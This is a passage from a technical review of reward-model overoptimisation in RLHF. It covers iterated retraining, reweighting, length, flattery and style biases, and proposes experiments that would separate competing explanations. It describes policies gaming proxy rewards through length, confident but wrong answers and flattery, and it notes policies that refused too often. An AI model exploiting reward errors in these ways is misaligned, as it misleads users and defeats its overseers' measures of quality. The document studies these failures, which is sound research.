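Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured gold curves through four rounds of retraining. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they had the gold model compare pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new proxy from the same starting point and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty.

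In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL whether the proxy was trained on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them or only the latest 1,000. Training on all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in the fourth.

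The runs that used only the latest comparisons are the most informative about distribution shift. Their proxies had no more labels than the first-round proxy, so the number of labels can't explain why the collapse disappeared. The responses, however, came from a different policy. Wolf and colleagues used four random seeds for this setting and eight for the others.

The policies were tested on 2,000 instructions that the proxies had not seen in training. A thousand comparisons can improve scores on these instructions only if the proxy's errors follow patterns that it can recognize in new responses. Separate, unpredictable errors on individual responses therefore don't easily explain the results. The results don't rule out heavy tails, because a recognizable feature can also cause extreme errors.

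Restarting each round from the base policy and optimizing it against the new proxy was also the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of sampling comparisons, a policy restarted from the base model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure to a loss of variety in its outputs after prolonged training. Fresh labels therefore don't necessarily repair a policy that has already collapsed, even if they correct the reward model.

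This complicates the formula for k rounds, which describes a policy that starts each round where the last one ended. That approach was the least successful here. Following the formula and stopping each round before its peak might have prevented the damage.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for distribution shift without collecting new labels. They argue that when a reward model lacks the capacity to represent human preferences exactly, ordinary training finds the best approximation for the base policy's responses. Even with unlimited comparisons, this may not be the best approximation for the optimized policy's responses.

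Their remedy is importance weighting. When they retrain the reward model, they multiply the loss on each pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, by

[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] · [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)],

which gives more weight to pairs that the current policy π is likely to write. With enough data, this is equivalent to training on pairs from the current policy. But the amount of data needed grows very quickly. At a divergence of K nats, only about one base-policy pair in e^(2K) is typical of the new policy, so their 278,496 pairs could cover a shift of about 6 nats.

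Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the current policy then loses only 5% of its weight, so the correction is slight. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy.

The full method clearly improved results. Over three random seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under standard PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model made the comparisons. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. They also separated the effects of the changes in single runs with the smaller policy:

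| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with part of the training state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweighted reward models in turn | 71.7% |

With the original reward model, moving the reference point for the penalty gave about two thirds of the total gain. The remaining 4 points are small enough to arise by chance in single runs. In another test, raising the weights to the powers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0% and 74.3%, a dip that the exponent doesn't plausibly explain.

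These experiments are weak evidence that shift causes the decline. In the main summarization runs, standard PPO levelled off rather than getting worse, and the original reward model was still useful once the penalty allowed the policy to move further. Reweighting also can't reveal an error on a kind of response that nobody has labelled.

### Updating the reward model from its own scores

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. They keep most of the reward model fixed. At every training step, they update only the layer that produces the score and a small module that reads the hidden states.

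The reward model's own scores determine its training pairs. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, and the method treats the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. If the reward model overrates a bad response enough to rank it first, the update reinforces the error. The method therefore can't correct extreme errors the way human labels could.

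The method still raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%, and a smaller policy's win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the chatbot win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states evidently contained useful information.

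But Huang and colleagues compare trained policies and don't measure whether gold reward rises and then falls. Their method also changes what information the reward model receives, so tracking the policy's shift may not be the only cause of the improvement. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that also improves the reward model during training, using samples from the current policy and self-supervision.

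### The same number of labels from different policies

A better test would hold the number of labels fixed and vary only which policy wrote the responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come close in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy with up to 200,000 human choices simulated by a much larger reward model. One method collected every choice on the base policy's responses. Another switched to the latest policy's responses every 25,600 choices, and a third updated both models every 64 choices.

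With the same number of choices, the methods that kept collecting labels on newer policies did much better. The best one also chose pairs on which its estimates of the preference disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what the base-policy method achieved with 200,000. This comparison therefore combines the effects of newer responses and of choosing informative pairs.

The experiment provides less evidence about the decline. For the base-policy method, Asghari and colleagues kept the saved policy with the highest win rate on a test set, so their comparison leaves out any later decline. They found that fresh labels improve what a developer can achieve, but they did not show that fresh labels prevent overoptimization.

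They also report that earlier online methods collapsed after some amount of training even though they kept receiving fresh labels. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, at a cost in performance. What prevented it was a small change to the policy update. The original update multiplies the change towards a response by

σ(U(y) − U(y′)) − ½,

where y′ is another response to the same prompt. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this quantity, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat whatever it samples. The constant contains no information about quality, so at least part of the collapse must have come from the way the policy was learning. Extreme proxy scores are also an unlikely cause, because the multiplier never exceeds ½ in size, however large U becomes.

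### Fresh labels also correct rare errors

If retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses removes a decline, the cause could have been distribution shift or rare, extreme errors. Retraining would correct such errors too, because optimization makes them common enough for labellers to find.

The earlier example, in which one base-policy response in 1,000 gets an enormous bonus, shows how large this effect can be. To learn that the bonus is worthless, the reward model must be able to detect what triggers it and must be trained on comparisons between responses with and without it. The number of such comparisons depends heavily on where the responses come from.

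| Source of 1,000 new pairs | Pairs with exactly one bonus |
|---|---|
| Two random base-policy responses | 2 |
| Two responses from a policy that gets the bonus half of the time | 500 |
| The winner of best-of-1,000 and a random base-policy response | about 630 |

Labeling the optimized policy's responses provides 250 times as many useful comparisons as labeling random base-policy responses, so it would help greatly even though the base policy's responses already contained every error.

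The necessary control is to collect the same number of new labels on base-policy samples. If labels on random samples work as well as labels on the optimized policy's responses, the reward model just needed more data. Some of the base-policy samples should be those with the highest proxy scores, to distinguish rare errors from errors on responses that only reinforcement learning reaches. Labels on these high-scoring samples would correct rare errors about as well as labels on the optimized policy's responses, but would do little for errors on responses that the base policy never writes.

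Wolf and colleagues ran parts of this comparison, as did Asghari and colleagues, but neither group labelled the base policy's highest-scoring responses as a separate control. The full comparison would only show where the errors occur. Labels on the highest-scoring responses would correct both a heavy-tailed bonus and a light-tailed trend that stops holding among rare responses, so telling the two apart would still require measuring the errors themselves.

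## Length and other systematic biases

A reward model that adds a small bonus for length makes a small error on nearly every response. Such a bias affects validation tests and gold curves differently than rare, extreme errors do. Calculations without a named source are new and unpublished.

Suppose gold reward V and length L are independent, each standard normal among the base policy's responses to a prompt, and the proxy is U = V + 0.5L. The proxy misranks about 15% of random pairs, so a validation test would reveal the problem immediately. Yet gold reward never declines as optimization increases, because the length bonus acts as independent, normally distributed error. In the earlier example of a rare, enormous bonus, validation hardly revealed the problem, but best-of-n lost nearly all of its gain.

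A length bias that is independent of quality therefore wastes optimization without making the gold curve decline. The curve declines only if extra length reduces quality beyond some point, as in the earlier example of a feature that stops helping. Length is also an unlikely source of heavy-tailed error if scores level off for long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Zhao and colleagues in which the relation between reward and length flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens.

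### How a reward model learns to reward length

A comparison records which response a labeller preferred but not why. If the preferred responses are usually longer, length helps predict the labels, so the reward model will tend to learn to use it.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured length bias on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers with preferences taken from upvotes, and RLCD has 40,000 synthetic comparisons of assistant dialogue. Always choosing the longer response agrees with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The trained reward models depended on length much more than one might expect from these figures. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

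Much of that correlation follows from the labels. Individual preferences are noisy, and a reward model predicts only the part that isn't noise, so length accounts for a larger share of the score than of the preference. If differences in length, score and noisy preference are jointly normal, a calibrated reward model with the accuracies Singhal and colleagues measured (61.5%, 70% and 80%) would have a correlation with length of about 0.5 on all three datasets. By this rough standard, the Stack model hardly over-relied on length, while the other two clearly did.

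Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual response pairs through training. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. When the gap was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, including in most cases where the reward model was confidently wrong. The models may therefore have learned much of what they did from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

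Balancing the data only partly helped. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy dropped to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against these reward models with PPO. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. They attributed the gain in proxy reward that remained after counting these within-range improvements to the shift towards longer responses.

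| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain from length | Share with a stronger KL penalty | Share expected under exact tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 85% | 52% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 44% | 30% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 81% | 45% |

The 98% is uncertain because few of the starting model's responses were as long as the trained policy's. The figure for the stronger penalty, which kept responses shorter, is more reliable. Stack's share may be low because its answers were already close to the length limit.

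The last column assumes that scores and lengths are jointly normal, in which case the share of exponential tilting's reward gain that comes from length equals their squared correlation. Length accounted for a considerably larger share of PPO's gain on every dataset. A policy can probably learn to write longer responses more easily than better ones, and PPO can produce longer responses than the base policy usually does.

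A longer answer can be more informative, so reward gained through length isn't necessarily error. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. They preferred policies trained against the learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

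These judges may prefer long answers, so Singhal and colleagues added a control that picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Length-only training without a KL penalty produced even longer responses there and won 53% and 51%. A preference for length therefore can't explain the whole result. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the policy to write more descriptive answers. They compared trained policies with their starting points, so these results don't show how much length contributes to a later decline.

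### Biases in current reward models

Some newer reward models depend much less on length, partly because their developers curated the training data to prevent it. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models, four of them recent, to score 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts. The average correlation between score and length within a prompt ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the models. At 0.17, length explains about 3% of the variation in scores, compared with about half for the WebGPT model. The contrast is large, although the prompts and policies differ, and opposite biases on different prompts can produce an average near zero.

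Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same five models for several biases, mostly on questions with known answers.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct answer at about 171 or 477 words, against a wrong answer | The older DeBERTa model favours the long version; several newer models penalize it |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer | Accuracy drops by 22.6% on average |
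| Flattery | A user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the model can judge correctly | Agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases |
| Position | The correct answer in different places in a list | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions |
| Writing style | How typical a response is of one language model compared with others | Correlation with score of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

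Correcting for length can go too far, since some newer models score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The other biases in the table also affect ordinary responses and don't require rare, extreme scores. Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and position biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. For flattery, the same technique couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without harmful side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

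Formatting can matter more than these averages suggest. RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, includes pairs in which the worse response is longer or more elaborately formatted. Lamparth and colleagues report that its top-ranked model chose correctly 89.0% of the time when style favoured the better response and 46.6% when style favoured the worse one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the pairs in which style favours the worse response, and human comparisons in which people rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the other.

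Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and colleagues of one of the five models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The audit found 10 features, out of 17 candidates, that the reward model favoured and a strong language model disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. A base policy would seldom write with triple spaces, so such a bias could act like a rare bonus. Wang and colleagues caution that an optimized policy will not necessarily learn to exploit the biases they found.

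Huang and colleagues list length, markdown, emojis and particular phrases among the patterns that policies exploit. Their training results show that length matters even when its correlation with the score is small. They used the Skywork model from the audit, for which that correlation was 0.13 on chat prompts. Reinforcement learning without their modifications made a Qwen policy's responses 43% longer and a Llama policy's 15% longer. The policies' win rates rose by 10.2 and 7.6 percentage points respectively, but by only 6.4 and 5.5 points on a version of the benchmark that adjusts for length, so by this measure length accounted for roughly a third of the apparent improvement.

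Other policies have improved without growing longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy's benchmark responses from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that took length into account, responses averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This result and those of Huang and colleagues compare trained policies, so they don't show whether length changes where gold reward peaks.

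### When the gold model shares the bias

A gold model that likes long answers would hide some of the damage. Let T be a response's true quality, and suppose the gold model adds a bonus g for each unit of length, so that V = T + gL. Then

measured gain = true gain + g × the increase in average length.

At the peak of the measured curve, true quality and the length bias's contribution to the score change at equal and opposite rates. If responses are still getting longer there, true quality is already falling. A shared length bias therefore makes the decline look later and smaller than it is.

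By the same equation, a length bonus shared by the proxy and gold models can only raise measured gold reward as long as responses keep getting longer. Gao and colleagues measured a decline even though their gold model had labelled the training data, so a length preference that the proxy copied accurately can't be the cause. For length to explain the decline, the proxy would have to reward it more than the gold model did, as the WebGPT and RLCD reward models seem to have done relative to their labels.

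Gold models probably have some length bias, because the people and language models that provide preferences have it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a rule favouring longer responses matched about 57% of human choices in each of two large datasets. Adjusting for length doesn't fully remove the bias. In another study they cite, a model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

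Written instructions don't always remove a judge's biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of a Gemma language model that was following a written constitution. The reward model gave flattery a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. If an experimenter used the same judge for both the training labels and the gold reward, the gold reward would count flattery as quality.

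The objection doesn't apply to checkable answers, because a correctness test doesn't give credit for length. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the high-scoring wrong programs tended to be longer than other wrong ones. The loss of accuracy was therefore certainly real, but a preference for length may have contributed to it.

### Gold curves with a length correction

If length causes the decline, even a partial correction should delay it considerably. In the earlier example, a feature helps at first and then hurts. If we add a second, independent kind of quality that the proxy scores correctly, halving the proxy's weight on the first feature moves the peak under exponential tilting from 25 nats to about 140 and more than doubles its height.

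Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty in the training objective. Win rates rose and then fell in both cases. The model trained with the penalty did better once win rates were adjusted for length, but did worse than the standard model at low KL. They conclude that the penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not relieve overoptimization and might have made it worse.

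This is evidence against length as the only cause, but the correction was incomplete. Park and colleagues, who designed the correction, found that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their penalized models' implicit rewards in 11 of 12 settings, according to Lamparth and colleagues. A stronger correction might have moved the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length predicted log(π/π₀), the implicit reward in DPO. Length predicted it best for the smallest models and at small KL budgets. The smallest model also declined soonest, which fits their hypothesis that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. But length explained the largest share of the reward before win rates fell, which is some evidence against a length-based explanation of the decline. This evidence isn't decisive, because length could explain a smaller share of a larger reward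 and still have a greater effect.

A length penalty didn't prevent the decline under PPO either. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which the GPT-4 win rates of three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters still fell late in training despite the penalty. The remaining fault that Miao and colleagues identified was that the policies refused to answer too often. They showed this with examples and didn't measure whether unpenalized policies refused less often.

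Lamparth and colleagues tested how correcting for length bias changes best-of-n selection with current reward models. They applied the correction of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction associated with length, and picked the best of 64 responses, a divergence of about 3.2 nats. On chat prompts, the corrected choices beat the uncorrected ones in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of the five reward models, but in only 46.2% for the fifth. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4% with the older DeBERTa model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points with the others. The effects were small at this level of optimization, but the experiment tested only one value of n.

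Another correction fits a curve to score against length over all prompts together and subtracts it from the scores. This reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the scores depended more on length, on average, after the correction than before. The overall correlation, a standard check, can therefore be misleading. One model's accuracy on mathematics also fell by 3.6 percentage points.

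### Moving from one bias to another

Removing a bias may only lead the optimizer to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 steps. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Correct answers to factual questions | Average stated confidence |
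|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, factual accuracy and confidence stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the loss. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization moved from length to confident wording. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a policy can shorten a response by dropping its hedges.

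The evidence is stronger for the harm than for this mechanism. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty was wide (29% to 52%). Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model rewarded these policies more for confidence. A penalty large enough to outweigh the rest of the score could also have reduced accuracy directly.

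Biases can also grow together. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either flattery or length also made it worse on the other. Removing one bias may therefore change the other errors, which makes it hard to assign each bias a fixed share of the decline.

Length probably explains part of the size of the decline, particularly with older reward models that depended on it heavily. It doesn't explain the shape well, because win rates still rose and then fell after a length correction under both DPO and PPO. Length most clearly affects what the final responses look like, though the refusals in Miao and colleagues' experiments suggest that even this can change when a penalty removes the benefit of longer responses. None of these experiments measured the tail of the remaining error, so a decline that remains after a length correction could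 come from other common biases or from rare, extreme errors.

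## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The evidence on tails, length, fresh labels and gold curves comes mostly from different models and responses, so it is hard to combine. Researchers could learn much more by running the six tests below on the same pool of responses. The designs and calculations are new proposals unless a source is cited.

### A shared pool of responses

The pool that Aouad and colleagues built, with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, is a good size. They used openly available models and public prompts, so other researchers can rebuild it. Once a gold model and a proxy have scored every response, three of the tests need only sorting and averaging. Two more need training for part of the work.

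About 1,050 of the pool's 1,048,576 responses fall in the top 0.1% of the proxy's rankings, or eight per prompt. If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and these responses are independent, their average has a standard error of 1/√1,050, or about 0.03. But responses to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. If a fifth of the variance lies between prompts, the standard error is about 0.05, and a drop of 0.1 is barely detectable. Spreading the same number of responses over 1,024 prompts would reduce it to about 0.03, but the gold curve would stop at 5.9 nats instead of 8.

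The gold score must also decline for some proxies on this pool, so researchers should try several, including weak ones, and keep those whose gold curves clearly turn down. Flipping training labels would make a decline easier to find but would add another cause for it. For checkable answers, researchers could use the public collection that Yano and colleagues scored. They could start with one of the reward models from that study, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, because accuracy declined particularly often with it.

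The gold model and the proxies should come from different families, because Afrin and Shihab note that related training data and architectures can lead judges to share errors. Researchers should also repeat each test on problems with checkable answers.

### Error tails within bands of gold reward

To measure errors, researchers first have to put the two scores on a common scale. Within each prompt, they can fit a line that predicts the proxy reward from the gold reward, and define the error X by

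U = a + b(V + X), with b = Cov(U, V)/Var(V).

This choice of b makes the error uncorrelated with gold reward, which rescaling both rewards to the same variance would not do. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.7, the rescaled proxy minus the rescaled gold reward has a correlation of −0.39 with gold reward, even when the proxy is a multiple of gold reward plus independent noise.

A large error on this scale may still be harmless. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. For example, if V is normal and U = e^V, the difference between them is heavy-tailed, but best-of-n always picks the best of the n responses.

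Sorting the responses into narrow bands of gold reward avoids this problem. Gold reward is almost constant within a band, so the spread of proxy scores there is the spread of the error. In the example of U = e^V, that spread is close to zero. If the error is independent of gold reward, the proxy scores will have the same distribution in every band apart from a shift, and its upper tail will be heavy if the heavy-tailed explanation is right. If the error depends on gold reward, its spread or shape will differ between bands. With ten bands of about 105,000 responses each, the top 100 errors in a band would give a tail index with a standard error of about 10%, if the tail follows a power law.

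To identify the type of tail, Gui and colleagues recommend taking the responses with low gold reward and plotting the logarithm of the share that score above s against s. The curve keeps getting steeper for normal error, approaches a straight line for exponential error, and flattens for heavy-tailed error. They did not draw this plot for their benchmark, which had only 32 responses per prompt.

When answers can be checked, researchers don't need to estimate the tail index. Gui and colleagues show, without assuming independence, that the odds that an answer with score s is right equal the overall odds multiplied by the density of right answers at s divided by the density of wrong answers at s. At high scores, this ratio approaches 1 under independent heavy-tailed error, grows without limit under independent normal error, and approaches 0 if scores are normal and those of wrong answers vary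 more. In the earlier example where wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, the share of right answers is 62% at a score of 4, 42% at 5 and 17% at 6. With independent power-law error and ν = 3, the share never drops below 50% at high scores. Yano and colleagues' fits to the scores of right and wrong answers come closest to this test, but they don't reach the extreme tail.

Pooling errors across prompts can make them look heavy-tailed when they aren't. Suppose the errors are normal for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the prompts and 2 for the rest. The pooled errors have the same kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, as a Student's t distribution with about 10 degrees of freedom. Researchers should therefore divide each prompt's errors by their standard deviation before pooling.

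A long lower tail of gold reward can also look like a heavy upper tail of error, because a response with a very low gold reward and an ordinary proxy score has a large positive error. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold rewards for four of their prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards low values. Responses with this kind of error stay in the lowest bands, and best-of-n rarely selects them.

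### Shuffling the errors

A more direct test removes the dependence between error and quality and leaves everything else alone. For each prompt, researchers compute the errors and reassign them at random among the responses. If s is the random reordering, response i gets the new proxy score

U′ᵢ = a + b(Vᵢ + Xₛ₍ᵢ₎).

Researchers could shuffle the errors among each prompt's responses, rerun best-of-n with the new scores, and average the results over perhaps a hundred shuffles. Shuffling doesn't change the gold rewards or any prompt's error distribution, including its most extreme values. If the decline in gold reward disappears, the tail of the error can't have caused it alone. If the decline is as large as before, it didn't require any dependence between the error and the gold reward.

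In the example where wrong answers vary more, accuracy fell to 31% at n = 60,000. After shuffling, right and wrong answers draw their errors from the same mixture of two normal distributions, and accuracy never falls, reaching about 92% at n = 1,000 and 96% at n = 60,000. Shuffling makes no difference to a proxy whose errors are already independent of quality, so a decline caused by independent Student's t error would remain.

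Some errors may be both heavy-tailed and dependent. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where the worst responses have the largest errors, strong selection drives average gold reward from 1 towards 0. The errors as a whole follow a power law, so after shuffling them, gold reward would still rise and fall, but it would return to 1. The difference between the curves before and after shuffling shows how much harm the dependence adds.

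*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) comes close to this test by comparing the best-of-n curves of trained proxies with those expected if each proxy were gold reward plus independent noise. With one of two gold models, gold reward declined for nearly all the proxies, and the paper suggests "more complex Goodhart's effects" as the reason. But independent noise can also cause a decline if its tail is heavy enough. Shuffling the proxies' own errors would settle this without assuming a noise distribution. If OpenAI still has the scores from Gao and colleagues' experiments, shuffling would also test Kwa and colleagues' view that dependence between error and gold reward explains the decline in those curves. Gui and colleagues shuffled questions among answers as a control, but this changes what the reward model reads and leaves any dependence in place.

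If the line fits poorly, the errors still depend partly on quality, and shuffling them changes how well the proxy ranks ordinary responses. One check is whether the correlation between proxy and gold reward within each prompt stays about the same after shuffling. Some prompts will have a negative b. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of their cases. The formula still works for prompts with a negative b, but the shuffled proxy will favour worse responses from the start, so they need a separate analysis.

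A temporary dip in gold reward after shuffling could mislead, because it can occur without any heavy tail if the errors mix very narrow and very wide distributions. Noise at the far end of the curve could also mislead. At n = 1,000, the estimate effectively averages about 15 responses per prompt and has a standard error of at least 0.02, which grows as n approaches 8,192. Averaging over many reorderings smooths only the shuffled curve.

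### Selecting among responses of similar length

If the decline comes from a preference for length, it should shrink when all the candidates have similar lengths. Researchers can sort each prompt's responses into 20-token length bands like those of Singhal and colleagues, run best-of-n within each band and average the gold curves. Smaller groups limit n, which alone may hide a late decline, so researchers should also run best-of-n within random groups of the same sizes as a control.

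The bands have to be narrow for long responses. If the longest tenth of responses formed one band, it would contain every response so long that its length makes it worse, and gold reward could still decline within that band. Bands also remove any real benefit of longer answers, so a lower peak isn't evidence of bias. The test is whether gold reward still falls after the peak.

Researchers could also shuffle errors only among responses of similar length, which would keep any link between error and length and break the others. If the decline remains under this shuffle but disappears under a full shuffle, the link between error and length is enough to produce it. The same method works for other features, such as lists, confident wording or the prose around a block of code.

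Comparing answers within length bands probably wouldn't remove the decline that Gui and colleagues found when the Tulu reward model saw answers without the questions. The reward model's top 1% of answers were about 3% shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer, so it wasn't simply scoring long answers higher.

### Comparing trained policies with the pool

Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the base policy never writes, and the pool helps measure how much this matters. Aouad and colleagues already apply exponential tilting to the pool's responses, which shows what ideal training would do with them.

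The tilted policy's average gold reward predicts that of a trained policy with the same average proxy reward. If the trained policy's gold reward is lower than predicted, something other than reweighting is reducing it. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work, so nobody has made this comparison on their pool.

The prediction becomes unreliable sooner than the size of the pool suggests. If scores are normal, raising the average by 2 standard deviations spreads the weight over the equivalent of about 150 responses per prompt. That number falls to 16 at 2.5 standard deviations and to about one at 3. The comparison is therefore reliable only up to about 3 nats, so researchers should save policies from early in training.

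Researchers can also match each response from a trained policy to base-policy responses with the same prompt and proxy score, then compare their gold rewards. For each prompt, exponential tilting gives responses with the same proxy score equal weight, so it leaves the average gold reward at each score unchanged. If the decline comes from the proxy's errors on base-policy responses, whether heavy-tailed or dependent on quality, the two groups should have the same average gold reward. If the policy has moved to unfamiliar responses that the proxy overrates, its responses should have a lower average gold reward than their matches.

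General damage from training would also produce a gap, but it would probably lower quality at ordinary scores as well as high ones. Distribution shift should do the most harm among responses with the lowest per-token likelihood under the base policy. The gap could also favour the trained policy, since Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

One training run per setting won't be enough. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can abstain from acting, found that repeated runs with the same reward differed by more than runs with different rewards. It concludes that comparing rewards requires independent training runs, because more test items can't make up for having only one run. If final gold reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, each setting needs about 17 runs to detect a difference of 0.1 between settings with 80% power, or about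 six to detect a difference of 0.2.

### Varying reward-model size and labels together

Earlier experiments varied the size of the reward model or the source of its labels, but the two may interact. A full design would cross at least two sizes of proxy with four ways of spending a fixed budget of new labels:

- no new labels
- comparisons between random base-policy responses
- comparisons that include the base policy's highest-scoring responses
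- comparisons between responses from the current policy.

With six runs each, these eight settings take 48 training runs, which is practical with models as small as those of Wolf and colleagues.

Comparing the label sources helps to distinguish a shortage of data, rare errors and distribution shift, as discussed for fresh labels. Training proxies of different sizes on each label source also tests capacity. If the proxy is too small, a larger one should reduce the decline whichever labels it gets.

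Best-of-n on the original pool provides a check because it selects only from the base policy's responses. If labels on the current policy's responses also work best there, their advantage probably comes from something other than covering new kinds of responses, such as containing more informative pairs.

The number and variety of prompts must stay the same across the label sources. The size of the gold model also limits the conclusions. Coste and colleagues explain that experimenters usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. Increasing the proxy's size toward the gold model's closes this gap, so a decline that disappears in the experiment might persist with human judges.

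### Bounding the proxy reward

The last test replaces the proxy score U with a bounded, increasing function of it, such as 1/(1 + e^(−U)) or the response's percentile among base-policy responses. This can't change the gold curve for best-of-n, which depends only on ranks, but it can greatly change the results of training with a KL penalty, which depends on the sizes of the scores.

The pool of scored responses can show how much tilting by the percentile instead of the score would change the gold reward, before anyone trains a policy. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward, which follows a standard normal distribution. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, exponential tilting by the score gives a mean gold reward of 2.45, and tilting by the percentile gives 2.28. Now suppose one response in 1,000 also gets a bonus of 1,000 points in the proxy reward. At the same divergence, tilting by the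 score gives a mean gold reward of only 0.007, because nearly all of the divergence goes into producing more responses with the bonus. Tilting by the percentile still gives 2.16.

A large improvement from the transform would therefore be evidence that extreme scores cause the damage in training. If the proxy only ranks the best responses in the wrong order, the transform won't fix this, and gold reward will still fall once the policy concentrates on those responses. The result also won't show whether extreme scores come from independent errors, so researchers should read it together with the shuffling test.

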